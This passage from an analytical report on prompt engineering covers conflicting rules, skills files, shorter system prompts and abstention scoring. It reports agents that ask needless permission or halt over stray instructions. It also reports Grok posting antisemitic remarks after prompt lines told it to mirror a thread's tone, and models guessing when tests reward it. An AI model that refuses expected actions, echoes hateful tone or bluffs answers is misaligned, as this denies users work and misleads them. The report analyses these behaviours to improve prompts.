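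Anand and Chattaraj say the JSON rule made the other four rules impossible to follow, but their own list of impossible pairs includes JSON with only two of them, the summary line and the heading. JSON can be entirely in lower case, and a line break after the opening bracket would have made the first line short enough to count as a title. The list also pairs the summary line with the lower-case rule, because "Summary:" needs a capital letter, so one of those two would have failed even without JSON.

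The list has 15 pairs of rules that can't both be followed, nine of which involve JSON. Anand and Chattaraj left such pairs in the stacks, reasoning that nobody removes them from real prompts. Their results therefore include both avoidable and unavoidable failures. In an average stack of 20, the listed pairs alone would limit a perfect model to following about 82% of the rules. Sonnet 4.6 fell 22 points short of that and GPT-5-mini fell 62 points short, so the impossible pairs explain only part of the decline.

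For the pairs that a model could satisfy, the paper compares the result with what independent rules would give:

> interaction = share of replies that follow both A and B − (share that follow A when it is the only rule × share that follow B when it is the only rule)

A clearly negative interaction indicates a conflict. Sonnet 4.6 always obeyed "exactly five bullets" and always included a section on assumptions when given either rule alone. When given the two rules together, it never satisfied both, so the interaction was −1. A reply could satisfy both by putting two of its five bullets in the section on assumptions.

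Sonnet 4.6 had 26 such conflicts among the 216 satisfiable pairs, or 12%. The exact percentage is unreliable because it falls outside the paper's own 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Another 42 pairs did better together than the formula predicts. For example, a rule that requires named sources tends to do better when another rule adds a section for them.

The paper's summary attributes the collapse to conflicts between pairs of rules. But GPT-5-mini, which collapsed furthest, had the fewest conflicts of the three models, and an appendix attributes its decline to the growing number of rules instead.

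### Rewriting the whole list

Anand and Chattaraj also tested a remedy that takes one call to a model. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the whole stack of rules as a numbered checklist, grouped by type. It merged rules that overlapped and stated which takes priority when two conflict, but it wasn't allowed to add or drop any. The checklist ended with a reminder to verify every item. A team can do this once and use the checklist for every request.

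Across stacks of 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised the average per-rule rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6's average fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The next table gives the rates at 20 rules, with two controls that test whether extra words or a new order would have the same effect.

| Version of the 20 rules | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
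|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Padded with extra words | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Sorted by type, not reworded | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

The controls hardly helped GPT-5-mini, so its gain came from the rewording. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already organises the rules as it reads them, while a weaker one needs that done for it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.6 lost more than 12 points when its rules were only sorted. The notes on precedence could partly explain its loss with the rewritten version. Telling a model to put one rule first allows it to break the other, and a strong model might have followed both without the note.

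Even with the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke two-thirds of the rules. The experiment also didn't test a prompt handwritten by a competent person, which would be the natural alternative for a shop with a messy list. If the shop uses a model for the rewrite, someone should read the notes on precedence, because they contain judgments such as whether speed or a complete answer matters more to its customers.

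### Side effects without a contradiction

A new line can affect behaviour that it doesn't mention. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested this on a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that scores job advertisements against a person's CV. They added one irrelevant job category to a shared file of rules and compared the scores for 12 advertisements, each run three times. The average CV-match score rose from 2.72 to 2.89 on a five-point scale. Adding a 200-line module about judging recipes had no detectable effect, and neither did changing headings and layout.

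No recommendation changed, so a team that checked only the agent's final advice would have missed the shift. The sample is small, and calling the edit "irrelevant" understates its link to the score, because the agent uses the table of job categories when it judges the match. The result is more useful as a warning about shared tables and definitions than as evidence that any line can disturb any other. Lin and Liu looked at four open-source agent systems and found that none tests for this kind of effect.

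Repeating an instruction can also change a model's behaviour. Suppose an agent issues a wrong refund, then emails the wrong customer, then cancels an order by mistake, and each time someone adds a line telling it to ask first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeated instructions such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model request permission for safe actions that the user expects it to take. It recommends one short policy that lists which actions need confirmation and which don't.

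GPT-6 Astra can stop early when instructions are unclear or conflict, and a single line in a skill file may be enough to cause this. An agent updating a price list might stop because a forgotten file contains an instruction to consult the finance team about prices. OpenAI recommends checking all skill files for stray instructions and telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. It also provides a prompt that instructs the model to name the file, quote the line, and distinguish what the line requires from its own interpretation. A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, so the developer should check it by deleting the line and running the task again. OpenAI has published no figures on how often either problem occurs.

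### Bans that bring a word to mind

Many rules added to fix a single failure are prohibitions, and a prohibition has to mention what it forbids. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway, and several researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The ban failed more often when the word was more probable without it. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of replies when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Even in the second group, the ban prevented roughly half of the uses.

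Rana also found that the ban itself had made the word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about one question in six overall. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models by placing other text between a ban on a word and the point where they measured that word's probability. The word was most likely to return after text on a related subject. But their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability much later. Any recently mentioned word becomes more likely for a while, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of banning the word from the effect of mentioning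 it. One of the largest models they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound in the word's probability.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a forbidden concept was easier to detect in a model's internal state than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned without a ban. The ban therefore partly suppresses the concept, but leaves more of it in the model's internal state than not mentioning it would.

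For the refund assistant, this is a reason to replace "Do NOT say that sale items are non-refundable" with "Sale items follow the same refund rules as other goods". The new sentence omits the false claim and also gives the right answer about the opened earrings. Rana recommends such rewording but didn't test it. For a habit with no obvious positive form, such as overusing one adverb, a ban may still be the best option.

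### A few lines in Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, because of a small number of instructions, it began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

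According to xAI, an update to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. on 7 July mistakenly added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The underlying model had not changed. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. Its engineers found the cause by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and rerunning the same tests. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another to understand the tone of a post and reflect it, and the last to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

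An author could easily approve the second and third of these lines after trying them on ordinary posts. But in a thread full of hate speech, reflecting the tone meant joining in. xAI says the lines led Grok to ignore its core values to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever views the thread already contained. The company deleted the instructions, then tested Grok again on the threads where the problem had occurred.

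This is xAI's account of its own failure, and the company hasn't published the tests. Other reporting gives reasons to doubt that old code was the whole cause. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's system prompt shortly before the incident. According to The Decoder's description of a New York Times investigation, Grok had been instructed to give "politically incorrect" answers by 6 July, before the faulty update. Another Decoder article calls the apology a flimsy excuse and attributes the affair to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics. Under either explanation, short instructions were largely responsible. The Times also found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

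Within days, xAI was patching Grok 4 again to fix two new faults (Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found jokes about MechaHitler. When they asked its opinion on a subject, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company added a sentence to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions. It also said it intended to correct the searches for Musk's opinions in the model itself, which would make the added sentence a temporary measure.

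### When a failure deserves its own rule

The case against patches is weaker when a failure is rare but very costly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once in 5,000 replies the assistant sends a refund to a fraudster's card, at a cost of £3,000. That averages 60p per reply. A rule that prevents 80% of these losses saves 48p per reply. If the rule also spoils 1% of other replies, and each takes £5 of staff time to put right, it costs 5p per reply. The shop should add the rule, even though it causes more wrong answers than it prevents. The shop also has to write test cases for the fraud, because a random sample of 300 requests would probably contain no examples of it.

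Vendors keep fixed rules for similar reasons. The guide that warns against repeating "ask first" still requires confirmation before purchases, destructive actions and changes to outside systems. OpenAI also advises developers to keep examples and style guidance that fix a measured gap in the model's performance.

Patches can also raise overall quality when someone checks each one against other requests. Li and colleagues accepted an edit only if it made the skill pass more tests in a separate set. After at most three such edits, GPT-6 Sol's score on new questions about scanned documents rose from 77.5% to 90.6%. On mathematical questions, two rival methods of revising skills lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score. One of those methods also checks for regressions, so checking doesn't guarantee an improvement, especially when there are few tests.

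*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a useful form for rules that come from failures. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. The method merges duplicates, narrows the conditions of rules that conflict, and keeps a link from each rule to the incident behind it. For the fraud case, the shop could write:

> If a customer asks for a refund to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order, do not issue it without staff approval. Pass the case to staff.

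The exception prevents the rule from blocking a customer whose old card has expired, and the link to the incident lets a later editor judge whether the rule is still needed.

Some rules work better as software than as text. The instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, contains the line "NEVER use `npm run compile`" for a certain type of file. *ContextCov* (2026) proposes turning such lines into automatic checks on what the agent does, since an agent can overlook a written instruction. Similarly, the shop's payment system could block any refund to a card that wasn't used for the order, whatever the assistant decided.

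Few of the shop's existing patches would qualify as separate rules. The end date of the Christmas return period and the method for refunding gift cards belong in the policy documents, where staff will update the date each year. The line about writing "your refund is on its way" repeats the general rule against promising an amount or date that the account doesn't show. If the assistant often breaks that rule, the shop should reword it and retest both the requests that failed and those that already worked.

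## Shortening a prompt and loading instructions on demand

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI also recommends shorter prompts for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15%, reduced total tokens by 41–66%, and reduced cost by 33–67%.

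Anthropic had already trimmed the prompt slightly in September 2025, from 188 lines to 169, with Claude Code 2.0. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) suggests that some of the deleted lines were hot fixes that the new model no longer needed.

### What the two results leave out

Anthropic has not named the evaluations or published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how small a loss the evaluations would have detected. It also made several changes at once. It dropped examples of how to use tools, deleted duplicate instructions, and replaced fixed commands, such as the rule on code comments, with appeals to judgement. It moved its procedures for code review and verification into separate files that Claude opens when it needs them. Some of the removed text therefore still reaches the model in some sessions, and the 80% refers only to the system prompt.

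OpenAI's leaner prompts likewise had fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions. The company doesn't say how long the prompts were before and after, how many runs it did, or whether "10–15%" means percentage points. It calls the ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. The reduction in tokens is plausible, because an agent calls the model many times during one task and each call includes the system prompt. If a prompt shrinks by 8,000 tokens and a task takes 50 calls, the model reads 400,000 fewer tokens.

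Neither result separates the effect of rules from that of examples or tool descriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's article, argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples constrain the new models. He says the models are more imaginative than the examples people give them. Anthropic has published no test of this claim.

### Weaker models seem to have kept the long prompt

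The cut applied only to some models. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the product management newsletter Product Compass, reports the length of the prompts its author captured from Claude Code.

| Model and setting | Words in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Opus, before the cut | 2,686 |
| Opus, after the cut, memory on | 830 |
| Opus, after the cut, memory off | 514 |
| Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 2,094 |

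The cut for Opus comes to 69% with memory on and 81% with it off. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had the rules against extra abstractions, error handling and comments. Anthropic hasn't confirmed these counts, and the capture used Opus 4.8, not the Opus 5 named in the announcement. But the counts fit Anthropic's statement that the cut was for more advanced models. At the start of July, Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default in Claude Code for Pro, Team Standard and Enterprise subscribers, so if the capture is right, many people were using the long prompt.

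Anthropic still sometimes recommends the deleted kind of rule, even for the strongest models. Its guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make output worse. But it also offers a paragraph for developers to add only after they see Fable 5 tidying code that nobody asked it to touch. The paragraph forbids needless abstractions and error handling, much as the long prompt does.

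### Removing one part at a time

Ablation, the method by which xAI's engineers traced Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines, can also show which parts of a working prompt are unnecessary. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same evaluations. For the refund assistant, the procedure could go like this:

1. Run the current prompt several times on a fixed set of customer questions, and score money, tone and referrals to staff separately.
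2. Remove one group, such as the worked examples, and change nothing else.
3. Run the same questions again and compare the results question by question.
4. Restore the group if it was correcting a failure. Otherwise leave it out and go on to the next group from the shorter prompt.
5. Test the final version on questions that played no part in these decisions.

Step 4 matters because two groups can have the same effect. The rule about naming what is missing and the example about the aunt's lamp both lead the assistant to ask for an order number. If the shop tests each removal against the full prompt, neither seems necessary, and the shop may delete both.

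*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation on model-written instruction files for coding agents. GPT-5.2 attempted the tasks with each version of the files.

| Version of the file | Solved, 138 tasks from lesser-known projects | Cost per task | Solved, 300 tasks from popular projects | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
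| Without advice on testing | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Without the project overview | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
| Without advice on tools | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but removing the testing advice significantly reduced cost, by 21% on the first set and 16% on the second. Removing the overview lowered the number of solved tasks in the first set from 94 to 86, a drop of nearly six percentage points. The test was too small to distinguish that drop from chance, so a company could truthfully report it as "no measurable loss".

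Experiments of this type therefore need large test sets. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, calculated that one would need about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change. Khatri adds that repeating each task barely helps, but in the paper's own simulation with 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point change from 13% to 58%.

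### Where the removed text can go

Well-designed tools make some instructions unnecessary. Claude Code's to-do list tool requires each item's status to be "pending", "in progress" or "completed". According to Anthropic, these permitted values already hint at how to use the tool, so the prompt needs no examples. The refund assistant's payment tool could similarly require an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Advice on using a tool can go in the tool's description, and Claude Code loads some descriptions only when the model searches for them.

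Tool design can't replace every instruction. Anthropic suggests giving long-running agents a tool that shows a message to the user word for word, but warns that Fable 5 rarely calls it unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it.

Settings and output schemas can replace instructions about form. GPT-5.6 has a setting for low, medium or high detail, which OpenAI recommends using to control the default length of replies. The model is already more concise than GPT-5.5, so a "be concise" instruction left over from an older prompt can make its answers too short. An output schema lists the fields that a reply must have and the values each may take. If the software enforces it, the model can't return anything else. The refund assistant's schema might have one field for any missing information and another for the outcome, limited to "answered", "unknown" and "passed to staff",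 though the assistant could still pick the wrong outcome.

Some bans can move from the prompt into code. The shop's payment system, for example, could block refunds to the wrong card. To stop agents from publishing their changes, Khatri put substitute programs in front of the real commands that rejected any attempt to save or publish a change.

### How a skill is found and opened

Longer procedures can go into files that the model loads on demand, an approach Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. The most common format is the skill, a folder with a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills. In a sample of 767,425, the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

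The file begins with a name and a one-line description. The refund shop might write:

> name: faulty-goods
> description: Use when a customer reports that an item arrived broken, stopped working or differs from its description.

At the start of a session, the model's input contains only the names and descriptions of the available skills. The model compares each request with the descriptions and opens any file that seems relevant. This adds the rest of the file to its input, which might include instructions to ask for a photograph, check the guarantee and refund the delivery charge. The model can then open a reference document or run a script from the same folder. Loading 30 skills of median length at the start would take 36,000 tokens, while loading only their descriptions, at 40 tokens each, takes 1,200.

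The saving depends on the model loading the file when it is needed. If the description were "procedures for guarantee claims", a customer who wrote "my kettle leaks" might not trigger it. The assistant would then answer from its general rules and could wrongly charge for delivery, and nothing in its input would show that a better instruction existed. Rules that apply to every reply or prevent expensive mistakes therefore belong in the system prompt, unless code can enforce them.

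In Li and colleagues' tests, failures often came after the agent had opened the file, so they conclude that finding it usually wasn't the problem. But people had chosen the skills for each task. In a separate experiment, an agent wrote its own skills, and a fresh copy of the agent was then supposed to use them. In ten of twelve runs the team examined, the second agent never listed, opened or mentioned them. The team had picked runs with extreme results, so this isn't a typical failure rate.

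*SkillBuffBench* (2026) identifies the same gap in the evidence, since a deployed agent has to choose from whatever skills its owner has installed. The benchmark will compare agents in this situation with agents that have no skill and agents given a hand-picked one. Its design and tasks have been published, but no results yet.

### Instruction files that agents obey without solving more tasks

AGENTS.md files work differently, because the agent receives the whole file in every session. More than 60,000 public software projects have one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help, with four models each attempting every task once. The 300 tasks from popular projects came without AGENTS.md files, so a model wrote the files. For the 138 tasks from lesser-known projects, the team could also test the developers' own files. The table shows the share of these 138 tasks that each model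 solved.

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the model-written files lowered it by about two. Neither change was statistically significant, but the gap of about four points between the two kinds of file was. On the popular projects, model-written files made almost no difference to success but raised average cost by 20%. On the lesser-known projects, they raised it by 23%. Gloaguen and colleagues write that the developers' files raised cost by at most 19%, but their table gives 19% as the average. With these files, GPT-5.2's cost rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

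The agents acted on the files. They used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file present, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but it didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The model-written files probably added so little because they mostly repeat what an agent can read elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already contain.

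Khatri compared the two ways of delivering such information by testing Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 with no file, with AGENTS.md always in the prompt, and with topic files to open on demand. Claude succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The experiment had only 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for Codex, so it could have missed even a large effect. In two of the three projects, the topic files also contained ten to eighteen times as much text as AGENTS.md, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loading on demand.

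One fact in the files did change Claude's behavior: a warning that one project's full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it always present, and 1.67 times with the topic files. Its average time fell by about 24%. Khatri found this afterwards, in a handful of tasks, but one would expect such an effect, because without the warning an agent would learn that the tests are slow only by waiting for them.

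### Skills that supply a missing procedure

The results for skills are much better. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Each combination tried each task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% with no skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know most of the procedures.

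The average probably overstates what a typical skill contributes, because the team rejected proposed tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. This removed many of the cases where skills don't matter. The task set also changes between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) also used 87 tasks, but only 79 of them were among the 86 in an earlier study, and some of those 79 had changed.

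Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the number and total length of their skills.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| Shortest quarter by length | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
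| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Longer, up to the top 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

They conclude that compact skills work better than exhaustive ones and call these comparisons ablations, but they didn't remove anything from a skill and rerun the same task. Each row covers different tasks, and skills may be less able to help with the tasks that have long documentation. The striking figure for the longest skills comes from five tasks. A proper test would give agents a short and a long version of the same skill.

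On 13 of the 87 tasks, average results were worse with skills. The team found that some skills required a more elaborate method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would have used, or relied on software the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that a skill include the conditions for using it and a simpler fallback. The explanations are plausible, but the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could be chance.

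Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having none. Agents never opened some of these skills, and others contained confident mistakes. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and both agents that used it reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept that reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous. Sometimes writing the skill also took effort away from the task. The experiment had no control for this extra work, so it doesn't prove that models write poor instructions in general.

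### The case for long playbooks

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues against shortening prompts. It claims that people benefit from concise generalisations, but that a language model does better with long, detailed text and can pick out the relevant parts itself. It describes two ways in which trying to be brief does damage.

Brevity bias is the tendency of prompt optimisers to settle on short, generic instructions. In an earlier study of prompts for writing software tests, optimisation kept producing variations on "create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which leaves out everything specific to the program. Zhang and colleagues see the same risk in GEPA, an optimiser whose inventors present short prompts as an advantage.

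The other is context collapse, in which a model that rewrites its accumulated notes after every task may suddenly reduce them to a brief summary. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by the sixtieth step, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. This is a single case, but it is a reason to check what a model has dropped after tidying a long prompt. The one-call rewrite of a rule list guards against this by forbidding the model to drop a rule.

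Their method, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled. The update has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or harmful.
2. A second call to the model, the Reflector, examines the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call, the Curator, turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
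4. Ordinary software adds them to the playbook, updates the counters and merges entries that mean nearly the same thing.

No model edits the other entries, so a lesson from the first task remains unless the software merges or prunes it. The next table compares prompts for the model DeepSeek-V3.1, all built from practice tasks. AppWorld is a set of errands, such as splitting a bill among flatmates, carried out in simulated apps.

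| Test | Original prompt | Many worked examples | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld errands | 42.4% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Labelling terms in financial reports | 70.7% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| Financial calculations | 67.5% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical diagnosis | 75.2% | not tested | 76.4% | 90.2% |
| Writing database queries | 47.8% | not tested | 52.2% | 52.9% |

ACE also improved GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and helped Llama 3.3 70B a little. Much of the gain comes from the method of updating. On the easier AppWorld tasks, the average score rose from 53.3% to 70.3% with separate entries, but only to 56.9% when the model rewrote everything each time.

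These results show that compression can discard valuable details, but they don't show that length itself helps. On the financial labels, Zhang and colleagues limited the playbook to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens and got nearly the same accuracy (78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%). Either the playbook never outgrew the smallest limit, or what the software pruned made little difference to accuracy. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports better results than ACE with fewer tokens, using a method that also learns how to build the text. The method's prompts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

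A playbook also needs reliable feedback. When ACE updated itself during the labelling test without seeing the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The ACE paper acknowledges that some tasks need only a short instruction, such as a number game that a single reusable rule can solve.

Longer prompts also cost more to use. On AppWorld, the model processed more than twice as many tokens per task with ACE's playbook as with GEPA's prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can store repeated text and charge less for it, which cut ACE's input bill by 82.6% in their test. But GEPA's prompt would qualify for the same discount, so the playbook probably still costs more.

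### Knowledge and rules of behaviour

The two sides are mostly writing about different kinds of text. To choose among 139 financial labels, a model needs the right details about what each one means. Claude Code's old rule on comments only restricted what the model could do and gave it no information about the world. ACE's tests measured the accuracy of results, but not tone, needless requests for permission or rules that the model applied in the wrong place. So they can't show that a prompt can accumulate rules of behaviour as safely as it accumulates facts.

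Anthropic's advice on project files is closer to ACE than one might expect from its 80% cut. It recommends describing the project briefly and using most of the file for "gotchas", such as definitions that the developers keep in an unusual place. Li and colleagues found that the most helpful skills contained similar details, including exact file formats, the right data source and scripts with tested settings. Even a strong model can't work these out from general ability.

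The refund shop can store dozens of facts as separate entries, each with a date and a source, and let the assistant look them up. One entry might record that a particular courier marks parcels "delivered" when they reach the local depot. Entries can still contradict each other or go out of date, but an editor can correct one without changing the rest. The rule against promising money that the account doesn't show should stay in the system prompt, along with the few others that apply to every reply. The procedure for faulty goods combines facts and rules, and only some customers need it, so it suits a skill. Before moving it there, the shop should check that the assistant opens the skill's file when a customer writes only "it leaks".

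## Telling a model when to say it does not know

A customer asks the refund assistant whether a kettle bought in Britain will work in Canada. The shop's documents don't cover this, so any answer has to come from what the model learned in training. If the shop wants its assistant to help with general questions like this one, the assistant needs a way to decide when its own knowledge is good enough, as well as a rule for when the documents don't support an answer.

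### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to continue text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. The capital of France appears in many documents, while a private person's birthday may appear in only one obituary. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's error rate on facts with no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

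Later training removes many of these errors, but developers choose their methods partly by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and an abstention has no chance, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of ten, and under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 and a reply with invented facts 5 or 6. Some newer tests give abstentions more credit. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), each question asks for three facts worth a point each, and a model that admits it doesn't recognise the subject gets one point.

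This is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring to see whether it would guess less.

### The threshold rule

Their proposal is to penalise errors and to put the penalty in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

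> expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. The penalty therefore makes it worth answering in exactly the cases where the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

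The same rule can take other forms. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, award t points for abstaining and nothing for a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) subtracts t points for every answer, so at a threshold of 85% a right answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns zero. The best decision is the same under all three versions, but the model still has to estimate its chance of being right.

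Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it is told to abstain when unsure, it skips 30 questions, including 12 it would have answered correctly. That leaves 58 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

| Penalty for a mistake | Threshold | Score when it answers everything | Score when it skips 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 22 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | −50 |

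The instruction removes 18 mistakes but also loses 12 right answers. This lowers the score when there is no penalty for mistakes and raises it a lot when the penalty is 3. The model would have been right on 40% of the questions it skipped, so skipping them raises the score whenever the threshold is above 40%, which corresponds to a penalty of two-thirds of a point. The 12 unneeded abstentions leave room for improvement, because a model that skipped exactly the 30 questions it would have got wrong would score 70 at every penalty.

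In the last row, both versions do worse than a model that never answers, which scores zero. To score above zero, a model has to be right on more than a fraction t of the questions it answers. Here it is right on 58 of 70, or 83%, which is enough for a threshold of 75% but not for 90%.

Two OpenAI models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 hard factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if one point is subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

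### Naming the condition

A prompt author can state a penalty, tell the model to abstain when it is unsure, or describe the situation in which it should abstain. Kim and Jung (2026) compared these three approaches in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model pick a remaining option or output "ABSTAIN". A correct answer would have earned 4 points, and a wrong one lost 1. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was included.

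| Model | Penalty only | Abstain if uncertain | Abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

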